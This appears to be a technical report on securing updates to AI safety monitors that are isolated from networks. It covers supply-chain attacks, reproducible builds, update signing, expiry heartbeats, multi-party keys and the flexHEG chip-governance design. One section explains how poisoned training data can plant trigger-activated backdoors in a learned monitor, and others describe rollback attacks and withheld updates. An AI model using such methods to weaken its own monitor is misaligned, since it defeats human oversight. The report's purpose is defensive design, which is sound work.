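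The SolarWinds compromise is the clearest example of a failure at the build stage. Organisations trust the company's Orion product to monitor their networks and applications, which gives it a broad view of them. On 14 December 2020 SolarWinds told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that intruders had compromised Orion's build system and altered the updates released between March and June. According to SecurityWeek, the company notified about 33,000 customers, of whom up to 18,000 may have installed an altered version. That figure doesn't show how many organisations the intruders went on to spy on. Fortune (2020) reported that the company's clients included US government agencies.

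SolarWinds found that the intruders had planted a program in its automated build environment. The program inserted their code while the build machines were assembling Orion. The intruders had not modified the source code repository, so reviewers could have read every line of the source and found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the result as usual, and FireEye, the security company that uncovered the campaign, found the hidden code in a component with SolarWinds' signature. In a separate statement, SolarWinds called its build process "common throughout the software industry". The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is probably true.

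In a similar failure, the official website for DAEMON Tools Lite, a Windows program that imitates disc drives, offered altered installers between about 8 April and 5 May 2026 that carried the maker's genuine signature, according to *CVE-2026-8398 Detail* (2026), an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws. teiss reported that the maker, Disc Soft, confirmed interference with installation packages in its build environment.

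### Attacks on security tools in 2026

A safety monitor is more like a security tool than accounting software. It has high privileges, can observe a great deal, and its owner expects it to contact its maker regularly. In 2026, at least three security tools distributed malware through their own channels, and their makers confirmed all three incidents.

On 20 January, a regional update server for the antivirus program eScan distributed a harmful file to customers for about two hours. eScan says only a small subset of customers received it. The company confirmed the intrusion and the harmful file but disputes much of what outside researchers reported, according to SecurityWeek's *eScan Antivirus Delivers Malware in Supply Chain Attack*. Kaspersky reported infection attempts on hundreds of machines on its research site, Securelist.

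The eScan file also blocked further updates. The company had a repair ready but could not send it to the affected machines, so customers had to request it and install it by hand, according to Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise*. An isolated monitor likewise needs a second way to receive updates, because whoever controls its only update channel can close it.

Accounts differ on whether eScan's signature checks could have helped. Help Net Security reports that the file had a signature, while Kaspersky examined the file and found that the signature was fake and invalid. If Kaspersky is right, a strict check on the customer's machine would have stopped the file.

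Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known flaws in software. Many projects run it automatically when they build their products, so an intruder who alters Trivy also reaches the build stage of those projects. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers stole an access token from Trivy's release system in late February. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish a harmful version. Aqua removed it about three hours later, but the attackers published two more on 22 March.

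Replacing the credentials over several days may have helped the attackers. According to the project's advisory, which GCVE reproduces, they could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials as Aqua issued them. An owner who suspects that someone has stolen a monitor's update credentials should therefore revoke all of them at once, even though this stops updates for a while.

The harmful code ran before or alongside the real scan, so users received the results they expected. The attackers also moved existing version labels to point to altered code, including 76 of the 77 labels in one component. Someone who had deliberately stayed on a 2022 release would have received code from March 2026 under the old name. Users who had specified the exact hash of a safe version were unaffected.

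Aqua's commercial product was also unaffected. The company builds it on separate systems with separate credentials, and updates its copy of Trivy only after staff have reviewed the changes in the free version, so the harmful release never reached it. *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026), an alert from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), describes a campaign that reportedly began with Trivy and spread to other open-source projects.

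The third tool, cPGuard, protects web servers. On 2 November an attacker with stolen credentials uploaded false updates to its maker's file store, according to OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026). *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) reports that about 2,950 customer servers installed the updates in a little over 70 minutes and ran them with full administrator rights. That left people very little time to notice and step in. The attacker took about ten hours to get from a first look at the company's systems to the false update, a speed OPSSHIELD attributes to AI tools. This is plausible but hard to confirm, since the company has not yet found out how the attacker obtained the upload key.

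If the attacker needed only the upload key, cPGuard accepted updates from anyone who could upload to its file store. Requiring a signature from a separate key, kept on a machine that the file store could not reach, would have made the stolen upload key far less useful.

### What can protect the build?

Software engineers have three main defences for the stages before distribution, and each proves something different.

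A reproducible build always produces an identical file from the same source. Engineers have to remove anything that varies, such as the timestamps that many build tools write into their output. Two teams can then build the update on separate machines and compare hashes. A match proves that the file came from the stated source, unless something altered both builds in the same way. This comparison would probably have exposed the SolarWinds intrusion, because a clean machine working from the clean source would have produced a different file. It doesn't protect against harmful source code, because both machines would produce the same harmful file.

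The comparison also depends on the builders being independent. If one administrator's password gives access to both machines, or both teams downloaded the same altered compiler, the two files can match and still be harmful.

A build record, often called a provenance attestation, is a signed statement from the build system that lists the source version, machine and steps used to produce a file with a given hash. A customer can use the record to reject a file built on an unknown machine or from an unknown branch of the code. However, the record may be false if an intruder controls the build system.

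A record of which machine built a release, and from which source version, may also be accurate and still not help much. Aqua plans to publish such records for Trivy, but Trivy's attackers used a stolen account to start the project's own release system. An accurate record would have named the right machine, and would have exposed the attack only if somebody had compared the source version it listed with the versions Aqua's staff had approved.

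A public release log lists the hash of every release. The vendor can add entries, but nobody can remove one without being noticed. Such logs usually combine the hashes in pairs, then pair the results, and so on until one hash represents the entire list. Any change to an old entry changes this final hash. Proving that a file is on a list of n releases takes about log₂ n hashes, or about 20 for a list of a million.

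The log proves that a release is public, but not that it is safe. It prevents an intruder with a stolen signing key from secretly giving one customer a special version, as long as devices refuse unlisted files and somebody at the vendor looks for entries the vendor did not make. Observers also have to compare the final hashes that different devices receive, because a dishonest log operator could otherwise show each customer a different list.

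The AOMEI case is a good argument for keeping such a record. AOMEI, which makes a backup tool for Windows, confirmed that intruders had repeatedly altered files on its update servers between April and July 2026. Each change lasted only minutes before the intruders restored the original files, according to Martin and Greig (2026) in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates*. The security company ManageEngine warned AOMEI in June, but AOMEI could not find the cause, and the intruders struck at least twice more. AOMEI found traces only after ManageEngine told it exactly when one of the changes had happened.

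If the backup tool had accepted only files from a public log, the intruders could not have succeeded without leaving a permanent entry. But AOMEI might not have thought to log these files, which were settings for promotional pop-ups. The tool accepted them without checking where they came from. A monitor's update channel includes every file it accepts from outside, including a list of exemptions or a new set of test prompts.

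### Why model weights are harder to check

These defences work less well for a learned monitor, because training the same model twice does not normally produce the same file. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition affects the result. A common 32-bit format can't hold enough digits to store 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

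Graphics processors split each sum among many small units, and the order in which the pieces are added can vary from run to run. This usually changes the result only slightly, but each training step starts from the results of the one before, so the differences grow. Two honest teams with the same code, data and random starting numbers can end up with weights that differ almost everywhere, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

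Engineers can force a fixed order of addition, though this slows the computation somewhat. The two teams then typically need the same type of chip and the same software versions, which makes their builds less independent. The second team also has to pay for another training run, which might be reasonable for a classifier the size of Sangfor's guardrail but a serious expense for a much larger monitor. Both teams have to start from the same stored training examples, because a language model asked to write them again would produce different ones.

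A linear probe is much easier to check. Some standard ways of fitting one have a single best solution, so two teams with the same activations and labels should get the same weights and constant to several decimal places. For the 8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, the check compares 4,096 weights and a constant. An owner who wants a monitor that outsiders can rebuild has a reason to prefer probes, although probes need attention whenever the guarded model changes.

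Inspecting the weights does not solve the problem either. Someone who alters the training data or the weights can plant a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A monitor might reliably block dangerous commands unless they contain a certain odd phrase. In ordinary software, a reviewer could in principle find the code that checks for the phrase, but in a model with 1.7 billion weights, the behaviour may depend on small changes to many of them, and no single weight is meaningful on its own. Comparing the new weights with the old ones doesn't isolate the malicious change, because retraining alters nearly all of them.

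Testing finds a trigger only by luck. If a trigger occurs in one test prompt per million, 10,000 test prompts have about a 1% chance of including it. Systematic search is feasible only for very short triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take around ten billion years. Researchers who study the internals of models can sometimes find planted behaviours, but failing to find one does not prove that a model has none.

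A hash can still confirm that the weights in service are the ones the owner approved. To ensure that those weights deserve approval, the owner has to rely mostly on controlling what goes into them. For Sangfor's guardrail, that includes customers' conversations and the outside models that write its training examples. A reproducible build would verify the file but would not reveal poisoned examples, because a second training run on them would teach the monitor the same planted behaviour.

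### Is it safer not to update?

Not updating has sometimes kept out a compromised update, but these incidents don't establish that an isolated monitor should never take updates. About 15,000 of the customers that SolarWinds notified apparently never installed an altered version, and some of them may just have been slow to update.

NotPetya entered through an update to M.E.Doc, then spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier, in March 2017. It also used stolen passwords, so the fix alone did not make a machine safe. A company that avoided all updates would have escaped the M.E.Doc module but would still have had the Windows flaw, which other malware was already exploiting.

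Suppose that one update in 10,000 is malicious, a figure invented for this example because nobody has good data. An owner who installs 84 updates a year, as Sangfor's pace would require, has about a 0.84% chance each year of installing at least one malicious update. If freezing the monitor is certain to cause some loss from missed threats each year, freezing is the better choice only when a corrupted monitor would cause more than about 120 times that loss. The ratio is unlikely to be that high for a monitor that screens for gambling advice. It might be for one that stops a model from helping with weapons of mass destruction, though its owner would also lose more by missing a new kind of attack.

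The calculation assumes that the danger comes with the owner's updates, as it did with SolarWinds. The cPGuard attacker made several updates of their own instead of waiting for a legitimate one. If the monitor accepts new files at any time, installing fewer legitimate updates gives little protection against that kind of attack, so the owner also has to close the channel between updates.

Waiting before installing an update is a middle course between the two positions. Since June 2026 the code editor VS Code has waited two hours after an extension's release before updating it automatically, according to SC Media's *Supply chain*. A one-day wait would have avoided the harmful eScan and cPGuard updates and the Trivy release of 19 March. It would not have helped with DAEMON Tools Lite, where the altered installers were available for 27 days, or with ASUS and SolarWinds, where the attacks took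 months to discover.

Waiting also depends on other people installing the update first and noticing that something is wrong. A backup tool or an antivirus program has thousands of other users who might notice a problem, but a monitor whose owner trained its weights for one guarded model may have none. In that case, a day's delay is useful only if the owner spends it examining the update.

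## How can an isolated monitor recognise a genuine and current update?

An isolated monitor can check that an update is genuine as long as its owner gave it the right public key beforehand. Checking that the update is current is harder, because nothing in a genuine file shows whether a newer one exists. The usual solution is to put an expiry date on every approval, so someone has to keep bringing the monitor fresh approvals even when nothing has changed.

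### An offline update, step by step

*A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) describes a general design for updating small devices. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9019, as advice rather than a binding standard. The design suits an isolated monitor quite well because it covers devices with no internet connection and can deliver settings and keys as well as code. It relies on a manifest, a small signed file that specifies which devices the update is for, where it comes in the sequence of versions, and how to check the main file.

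Suppose a monitor runs version 41, and its owner has prepared version 42 with new weights and a new threshold. If the owner keeps the signing key on a disconnected machine, the update could go like this:

1. The owner computes the hash of the version 42 file and writes it into a manifest, along with the sequence number 42 and the type of monitor the file is for. The manifest can also name other components that the update depends on. For a probe, that would include the version of the guarded model it was fitted to.
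2. Someone takes the manifest to the signing machine, which has never been on a network. The signers compare the hash with one they have computed themselves, and the machine signs the manifest. The weights can stay outside, since the hash stands in for them.
3. A carrier brings the manifest, signature and weights to the monitor as one bundle, on a new drive kept for this job.
4. The monitor's installer checks the signature against its stored public key. It then computes the hash of the weights it received and compares this with the hash in the manifest.
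5. The installer compares sequence numbers and continues only because 42 is higher than 41.
6. The installer writes version 42 into spare storage and leaves version 41 intact, so a power cut halfway through does no harm. The monitor restarts, and its bootloader, a small program that runs before everything else, checks the signature again before starting the new version.
7. If version 42 is invalid or does not start, the bootloader needs a way to recover. Moran and colleagues say there are only two. It can start another valid version already on the device, or it can obtain a new one, usually with a minimal recovery program that can do little except install updates.

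Going back to version 41 is quicker, but the recovery program still works when both stored versions are bad. Storage is cheap enough that the owner of an AI monitor can usually have both fallbacks. Moran and colleagues assume that at least a minimal part of the bootloader never changes, because a failed update to that part could leave the device unable to start.

The installer also has to read the manifest before it can check the signature. Whoever prepares the drive can therefore give the code that reads the manifest any input, so that code should be short and simple.

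A data diode can replace the carrier in step 3. For updates, the owner points it inwards, the reverse of the nuclear rule described earlier, so that files can enter but nothing can leave by the same path. This protects the secrecy of what the monitor handles, such as users' conversations, but does little to stop a harmful file, which would travel in the permitted direction.

The sender gets no acknowledgement through a diode either, so in practice it has to send each file several times or add redundant data, and somebody has to read the installed version number off the monitor's screen. A second diode pointing the other way would solve this, but the pair would amount to a two-way connection.

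### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that a holder of the key approved a file, not that the file is correct. The SolarWinds intruders exploited this, but an honest mistake can be signed too. Suppose an engineer means to lower a threshold from 7 to 6 and types 60. If the signers don't notice, every monitor will accept the signature, install the file and stop flagging anything.

A wrong signature has serious consequences because, as Moran and colleagues put it, "an update is essentially authorized remote code execution". Their design therefore separates a signer's identity from the signer's permissions. The monitor stores a list of keys and what each key's holder may change. For a device in critical infrastructure, Moran and colleagues suggest requiring two signatures, one from the update's author and one from the device's operator.

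The same rule would work for an AI monitor. The developer's signature would show that the developer made the update, and the site operator's would show that the operator wants it running at that site. An intruder at the developer could then not change the monitor without the operator's signature. But that signature adds little protection if the operator signs whatever the developer sends.

### Old updates

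The March 2026 version of Sangfor's guardrail missed most harmful requests about gambling, and a later version fixed this. If the company signs its releases, the March version's signature is still valid. An intruder who could reinstall that version could carry out a rollback attack, bringing back the weakness without forging anything.

The defence is the comparison in step 5, supported by a counter that can only increase. Restoring an old copy of the disk would reset a counter stored on it, so the counter has to be in hardware that such a restore can't change.

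A rising counter also makes legitimate repairs harder. If the counter moves to 42 as soon as the installer writes version 42, the bootloader will refuse to return to version 41 if the new version fails. A sensible design leaves the counter at 41 until version 42 has started and passed its checks. If a problem appears later, the owner can sign the contents of version 41 again as version 43, but this requires another trip to the signing machine while the monitor is malfunctioning.

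An intruder could also block updates by getting a monitor to accept the largest version number its counter can hold. The monitor would then reject every later update as old. The Update Framework, a free specification for secure updates, calls this a fast-forward attack. Limiting how far the number can jump in one update would be a simple precaution.

### Withheld updates

A counter doesn't help if the new version never arrives. Suppose version 43 closes a serious gap, and an intruder removes it from the drive or keeps supplying version 42. The monitor receives nothing false, so it can't tell this attack from a month in which the owner released nothing.

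According to an early specification of The Update Framework, anyone who can intercept a device's communications can always block its updates, and the framework aims only to make sure that the failure is noticed. The framework, which grew out of the update system for the anonymity network Tor, splits responsibility for vouching for an update among four roles. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* lists these as root, targets, snapshot and timestamp. Each role has its own keys and signs its own small file.

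| Role | What its file lists | What a thief could do with this role's keys alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | The keys for all four roles | Replace the other keys, and so do anything |
| Targets | The hash and size of each update file | Little, because the snapshot would not match |
| Snapshot | The current version of each targets file | Little, because the timestamp would not match |
| Timestamp | The current snapshot | Make an old version look current |

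The split lets the owner store the keys in different places. The root and targets keys are dangerous if stolen and needed only occasionally, so they belong on disconnected machines. The timestamp key has to sign something every few days or even hours, so it usually sits on a connected server, where it is easier to steal. However, a thief could use it only to withhold updates, not to create them.

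Each of these signed files has an expiry date. A timestamp file might list snapshot 42 as current and expire after seven days. If an intruder keeps replaying that file, the monitor will have no valid timestamp on the eighth day and can raise an alarm. An intruder without the keys can therefore hide a new version for no longer than the expiry period.

A monitor behind an air gap therefore needs a delivery every week, even when there is no update. Only the timestamp file has to change, so the delivery can be very small, and a person could carry it as a printed code for a camera to read. A longer expiry period would mean fewer deliveries, but the monitor could miss more updates without noticing. If updates came as often as they do for Sangfor's guardrail, it could miss about 21 with a three-month expiry period, compared with one or two with a one-week period.

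Sigstore, a project that provides free signing tools, calls these regular statements "heartbeats". Its article *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes them as by far the most controversial part of the framework, because they address a narrow threat. The complaint is fair for most software, where an attacker gains little by delaying one customer's update. Heartbeats are easier to justify for a safety monitor, because anyone planning to exploit a particular gap in the monitor has a direct reason to hold back the update that closes it.

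The owner also has to choose what happens when the last statement expires. If the monitor shuts down and the guarded system keeps running, an intruder can switch off the monitor by withholding the next statement. It is better for the monitor to keep working with the version it has and raise an alarm that people outside will see. For the most dangerous uses, the owner might also have it restrict the guarded system until a new statement arrives.

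### Without a trusted clock

Expiry dates only work if the monitor has the right date. A few minutes of drift do not matter, but the monitor can accept an expired statement if its clock has stopped, been set back, or returned to its factory date after a battery died.

Such a monitor can still reject forged files and older versions, because neither check uses the date. But it can no longer detect that updates have stopped arriving.

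A monitor without a trusted clock can partly compensate in two ways. It can store the latest date it has seen in a validly signed file and refuse to set its clock earlier than that. This limits how far an intruder can turn the clock back, but does not move it forward. The monitor can also count its hours of operation and require a new statement after, say, 170 hours, though this count excludes time spent switched off.

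A third method shows that a statement is fresh without using a clock. The monitor displays a long random number, and someone takes it to the owner, who signs it together with the current version number. Since nobody could have predicted the random number, the owner must have signed it after the monitor displayed it. An intruder can still stop the signed reply from arriving, but can't substitute an old one. The random number has to leave the isolated area, which an inward diode prevents, but a person can copy it by hand.

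### Approval by several signers

The methods described so far all depend on the signing keys. If there is only one key, anyone who steals it can compromise the monitor, and a repair can be delayed because the signer is ill. Instead, n people can each hold a key, with the monitor accepting an update once any k of them have signed it.

Suppose that in a given year each key has a 1% chance of being in a thief's hands, that each signer has a 10% chance of being unavailable when an urgent update is ready, and that all these events are independent. With three of five signers, the thief needs at least three keys. The chance of exactly three is

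10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.0000098,

where 10 is the number of ways to choose three keys out of five. The chances of four or five are so small that the total is still about 0.001%. The update stalls if at least three signers are away, which has a probability of about 0.9% by the same method.

| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief can approve an update | Chance that an urgent update stalls |
| --- | --- | --- |
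| One of one | 1% | 10% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| Five of five | 0.00000001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five signers is about 1,000 times safer against theft than relying on a single signer, and about 12 times less likely to stall. Requiring all five goes too far, because it reduces a risk that was already tiny and leaves the owner unable to make an urgent repair 40% of the time.

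Independence is a strong assumption here, as it was for redundant protections in a refinery. Suppose that 5% of each key's risk comes from a flaw in signing software that all five people use. That flaw has a probability of 0.05% and gives the thief all five keys at once. The risk with three of five signatures required rises from 0.001% to about 0.05%, some fifty times as high. With all five required, it is also about 0.05%, so requiring the extra signatures adds almost no protection.

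Shared software can also lead signers to approve the wrong file, even if nobody steals a key. If it displays version 42 but passes the hash of a different file to the key, five careful people will each approve something they have never seen. To be independent, the signers need different machines and different hashing programs, and preferably different employers. Five signers from one office may also all be away for the same holiday.

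### flexHEG, a design for AI chips

The most detailed public proposal for updating an isolated AI monitor is in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes flexHEG, a system that adds a second processor to each AI chip and seals the two together in a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor, called the guarantee processor, observes everything that goes into and out of the AI chip and can stop the chip from working. It could check, for example, that nobody has used the chip in a training run above an agreed size. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the system erases the secret keys inside and can also disable the chip permanently.

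In this report's terms, the AI chip is the guarded system and the guarantee processor is its monitor. The update problem is harder here than in a refinery because the chip's owner may have a reason to keep the monitor out of date. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) addresses this problem with four mechanisms.

**Approval by k of n parties.** The processor computes the hash of the new firmware and accepts the update once k different parties on its list have signed it. The required number of signatures can depend on the change. Replacing the whole system might require a large majority, while moving a setting within a fixed range might require a smaller one. This would suit a learned monitor, whose threshold needs adjusting more often than its code, as long as no value within the permitted range would disable the monitor.

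If a chip only has to prove what it has been doing, its owner can install updates voluntarily, because the proof includes the firmware version in use. Forcing an owner to accept a new rule would require each chip to have a licence that expires after a set time and states the oldest firmware version allowed. The processor blocks the chip if it has no valid licence or its firmware is older than the licence permits. The licence is a signed file, so it can arrive by any route, including on a drive carried to a chip behind an air gap.

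An expired licence stops the guarded system, whereas an expired timestamp file in The Update Framework only reveals that something is wrong. Checking whether a licence has expired requires a trusted clock. Petrie and Aarne consider counting the chip's operating cycles instead, but point out that an owner could save up cycles by secretly leaving the chip idle.

How long an owner can ignore a new rule depends on the length of the licence. An owner who has just received a three-month licence can ignore the rule for three months. If renewal dates are spread evenly, the average chip could keep using the old version for about six weeks. Weekly licences would cut this average to three or four days, but would require 52 deliveries a year to every isolated site. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending frequent licences through an inward data diode, so that operators worried about secrecy can accept them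 without opening a path for data to leave.

The signers could promise never to impose certain restrictions, but the promise is weak if they can also update the code that enforces it. The processor could instead contain a permanent baseline version of the code that lets the chip run at reduced performance whatever the signers do. But if researchers find a security flaw in this version, they can patch it only if the chips' users cooperate, and users who benefit from the flaw have no reason to. The performance level is also difficult to set, because a generous baseline would let users escape most future rules and a very slow one would hardly differ from having none.

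FlexHEG is a research proposal, and its designers expect early versions to compromise on security. They estimate that hardware built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work to displace older chips in the most advanced AI development. The security of the enclosure is also uncertain. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices on sale had the highest rating for physical protection in the relevant US standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but it was unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a government.

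An owner could use update mechanisms such as multi-party approval and expiring licences even for an AI monitor on an ordinary server in a locked room. These would protect against a stolen key or a negligent operator, but not against someone who could take the server apart.

### Who holds this power?

Unlike ordinary updates, licences let their signers shut chips down by withholding signatures. If a licence needs k of n signatures, any n − k + 1 signers can block it. With three of five, that takes three refusals. With four of five it takes two, and with five of five a single signer can stop every chip once the current licences run out. Raising k makes it harder to impose a bad rule but easier to cause a shutdown. The permanent baseline is meant to limit the danger of a shutdown.

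A country that bought such chips would depend on signatures from its rivals, and might reasonably see the chips as a means of coercion. Petrie and colleagues propose flexHEG partly because they think it would be extremely difficult to find or create an authority that all major powers would trust. They want open designs that any party can inspect, and approval rules that prevent any one party from imposing restrictions alone. If the inspections are thorough, this addresses the worry about hidden functions fairly well, but the worry about authority partly remains because somebody still has to choose the signers and the value of k.

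In Petrie and Aarne's design, an update can change the rules for accepting later updates, including who may sign them. This is useful when a signer loses a key or an organisation closes. But any k signers, the number needed to approve an update, could together remove the others permanently unless the device requires more than k signatures to change the list of signers.

Within a single company, if the team that builds the guarded model holds enough keys to update the monitor, the monitor has little organisational isolation, however good the cryptography is. Giving keys to a separate safety team and an outside evaluator would help. But if the evaluator also had to sign regular licences, the company's systems could stop because of a contract dispute or because the evaluator went out of business. A regular licence therefore needs a lower k, or more possible signers, than a change to the monitor's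 code.

### Verification keys age too

A public key can be safe when the owner seals the monitor and unsafe ten years later, because people get better at working out the secret key from the public one. RSA, one of the most widely used signature schemes, shows how. Its public key contains a number N, the product of two secret prime numbers, and an exponent e. The signer turns a hash h into a signature s with a secret exponent d, and anyone can check the result:

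s = h^d mod N, and then s^e mod N = h,

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. In a toy version, N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. The signature for h = 4 is 16, because 4⁷ leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, and the check works because 16³ leaves a remainder of 4. Anyone who notices that 33 = 3 × 11 can calculate d and sign whatever they like. Real keys are safe only because nobody can factor a number hundreds of digits long.

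The record for factoring such numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the record was broken twice in 16 days in September 2026. The first number had 862 bits, which *New RSA number factored* equates to the security of a 74-bit key in ordinary encryption. Weis factored the second, which had 896 bits, with the help of Claude (*RSA-896*, 2026).

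*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, estimates that factoring the 896-bit number took the equivalent of about 30 years on one graphics processor. Weis spread this work over as many as 2,048 processors for ten days. The website estimates that a 1,024-bit key would take roughly 30 times as much work. On that estimate, 10,000 similar processors could break a 1,024-bit key in about a month, so a large company or a government could break the key of a monitor that still relies on one. The 2,048-bit keys now in common use would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit number, so these records alone do not threaten them.

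Two other developments might make an update's signature less trustworthy. A large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the two common kinds. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not identify the affected schemes, but said there was no immediate threat to the public. They also said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

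NIST (2026) also remains confident in its standards and urges organisations to speed up the change, starting with critical systems. According to *Is RSA broken?*, NIST's general timetable deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve schemes after 2030 and disallows them after 2035. The National Security Agency (NSA) wants operators of US national security systems to move sooner. In *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, which applies directly to a sealed monitor with a fixed key.

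The choice of new scheme is less obvious. One of NIST's signature standards, ML-DSA, relies on a mathematical structure called a module lattice, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported a new quantum method for attacking some module-lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the method would need vastly more computation against NIST's standards than earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. But the panel expects the method to improve. It advises using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and making each scheme easy to replace. For a monitor, combining schemes means accepting an update only if two signatures of different types are both valid, because if either were enough, an attacker would need to break only the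 weaker scheme.

In 2021, Moran and colleagues recommended post-quantum schemes, such as hash-based signatures, for bootloader code that nobody can change. Hash-based signatures don't rely on number theory or lattices. In the simplest version, the signer picks two random secrets for each bit and publishes the hash of each secret. Revealing the first secret signs a 0, and revealing the second signs a 1. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed secret and comparing the result with the published hash. A forger would have to find an input that produces a published hash, and no known method makes this practical, even with a quantum computer. Signing a 256-bit hash takes 256 pairs of secrets.

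Each set of pairs is safe for only one message, because signing a second would reveal more of the secrets and let a forger combine them to sign a false message. Practical schemes therefore combine many one-time sets under a single public key. A key with 1,024 sets would last about 12 years at Sangfor's 84 updates a year, or about seven and a half if it were also used to sign a weekly statement that the version is current.

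The signing machine has to record which sets it has used. If someone restores it from an old backup, it may use the same set twice, so the signer needs protection from rollback just as the monitor does. The NIST standard SLH-DSA doesn't require this record. Its signatures are larger, but they are still tiny compared with a file of model weights.

The owner can easily replace a key that is still secure by signing the new key with the old one and delivering it as an update, along with any code the new scheme needs. In The Update Framework, the required number of old root keyholders and the required number of new ones must sign each new root file. A monitor that has been out of contact for years has to process every intermediate root file in order, so the carrier should bring all of them.

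Once an attacker has broken the old key, the monitor can't rely on it to verify a replacement, because the attacker can sign a new key as convincingly as the owner can. Someone then has to go to the monitor and install the new key by hand. If the old key is in permanent memory, the owner has to replace the hardware.

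## How quickly should a patch be installed, and what must be checked first?

An owner should keep testing a patch only while the testing prevents more harm than the unpatched fault causes. That may mean a few days of testing for an ordinary fault, or installing the patch at once if attackers are already using the fault. Even in a hurry, the owner should first run the new version on equipment similar to the live system, find out what else it can affect, and confirm that the old version can be restored.

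### Where the time goes

A fault stays open from when it appears until the last affected monitor is patched. Isolation lengthens some parts of that period much more than others.

| Stage | What happens | Effect of isolation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Someone notices that the monitor is wrong | Longer, because error reports do not leave on their own |
| Repair | Engineers find the cause and prepare a change | Longer if they have to fetch data from inside |
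| Testing | They try the change on a copy of the monitor | Little, if they have an accurate copy outside |
| Approval | Authorised people sign the change | A little longer if the signing machine is offline |
| Transport | The change travels to the monitor | Much longer: hours or days instead of seconds |
| Installation | The monitor checks the change and starts using it | Longer, because someone usually has to be there |

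Carrying a patch across an air gap takes time, but this is often not the largest part of the delay. The patch had existed for about six months before the worm reached Davis-Besse, but the engineers there did not know about it. Sangfor's rounds of 16 to 24 hours start only once staff have confirmed a threat. If faults go unnoticed for a month, an owner would gain more by finding them sooner than by paying for faster couriers.

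An owner can improve detection without opening a way into the monitor. The monitor can run its stored test prompts every night and send the totals out through a data diode or show them on a screen. To save time, the owner can also book the carrier and the signers while tests of the patch are still running.

### How long to test

The numbers in this example are invented. An open fault costs 2 units of harm a day, and a bad update, meaning one that breaks the monitor or makes it less accurate, costs 200. Without any testing, 5% of updates are bad. Two days of testing lower that to 1%, and ten days lower it to 0.5%. If the owner tests for t days, and p(t) is the chance that the update is still bad after that, the expected cost is

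2t + 200 × p(t).

Installing the patch at once gives an expected harm of 0 + 10 = 10 units. Testing it for two days first gives 4 + 2 = 6, and testing it for ten days gives 20 + 1 = 21. The first two days of testing are worthwhile because they remove 8 units of expected harm from the patch and add 4 from the delay. The next eight days remove only 1 more unit and add 16.

The best delay moves a long way when the daily cost of the fault changes:

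| Daily cost of the open fault | No testing | 2 days | 10 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (hard to exploit) | 10 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 2 (the original example) | 10 | 6 | 21 |
| 20 (attackers are using it) | 10 | 42 | 201 |

Of these three choices, installing at once is best when the fault causes a loss of more than 4 units a day, and testing for ten days is best when the loss is less than 0.125 units a day. The daily loss can rise suddenly when a patch is released, because attackers can often find the fault by comparing the old and new versions. An isolated monitor that is still waiting for its copy may therefore be in more danger than before the patch existed.

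A three-day journey to an isolated monitor adds 6 units of harm to every total in the original example, so the ranking doesn't change. But a bad update is worse behind an air gap, because undoing it may take another journey. If a bad update does 300 units of harm instead of 200, skipping the tests makes sense only if the fault does more than 6 units of harm a day. Updates to an isolated monitor therefore need somewhat more testing than updates to a connected one with the same fault.

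The weakness of any such model is that nobody knows p(t) in advance. An owner can roughly estimate it from past updates by recording how many were bad and how long each problem took to appear.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security monitor that runs on customers' computers and can block harmful programs. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. New program code for Falcon goes through long testing and certification by Microsoft, but new detection rules reach customers much faster, as data files that the installed code interprets.

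On 19 July 2024, one of these data files crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. Microsoft put that at under 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but the crashed devices included machines at hospitals and airlines.

The fault had been present since February. A new type of rule had 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Until July, every rule of this type accepted any value in the last field, so the code never tried to read the missing one. Then a new rule required a specific value in that field, and Windows crashed when the code read past the end of its list.

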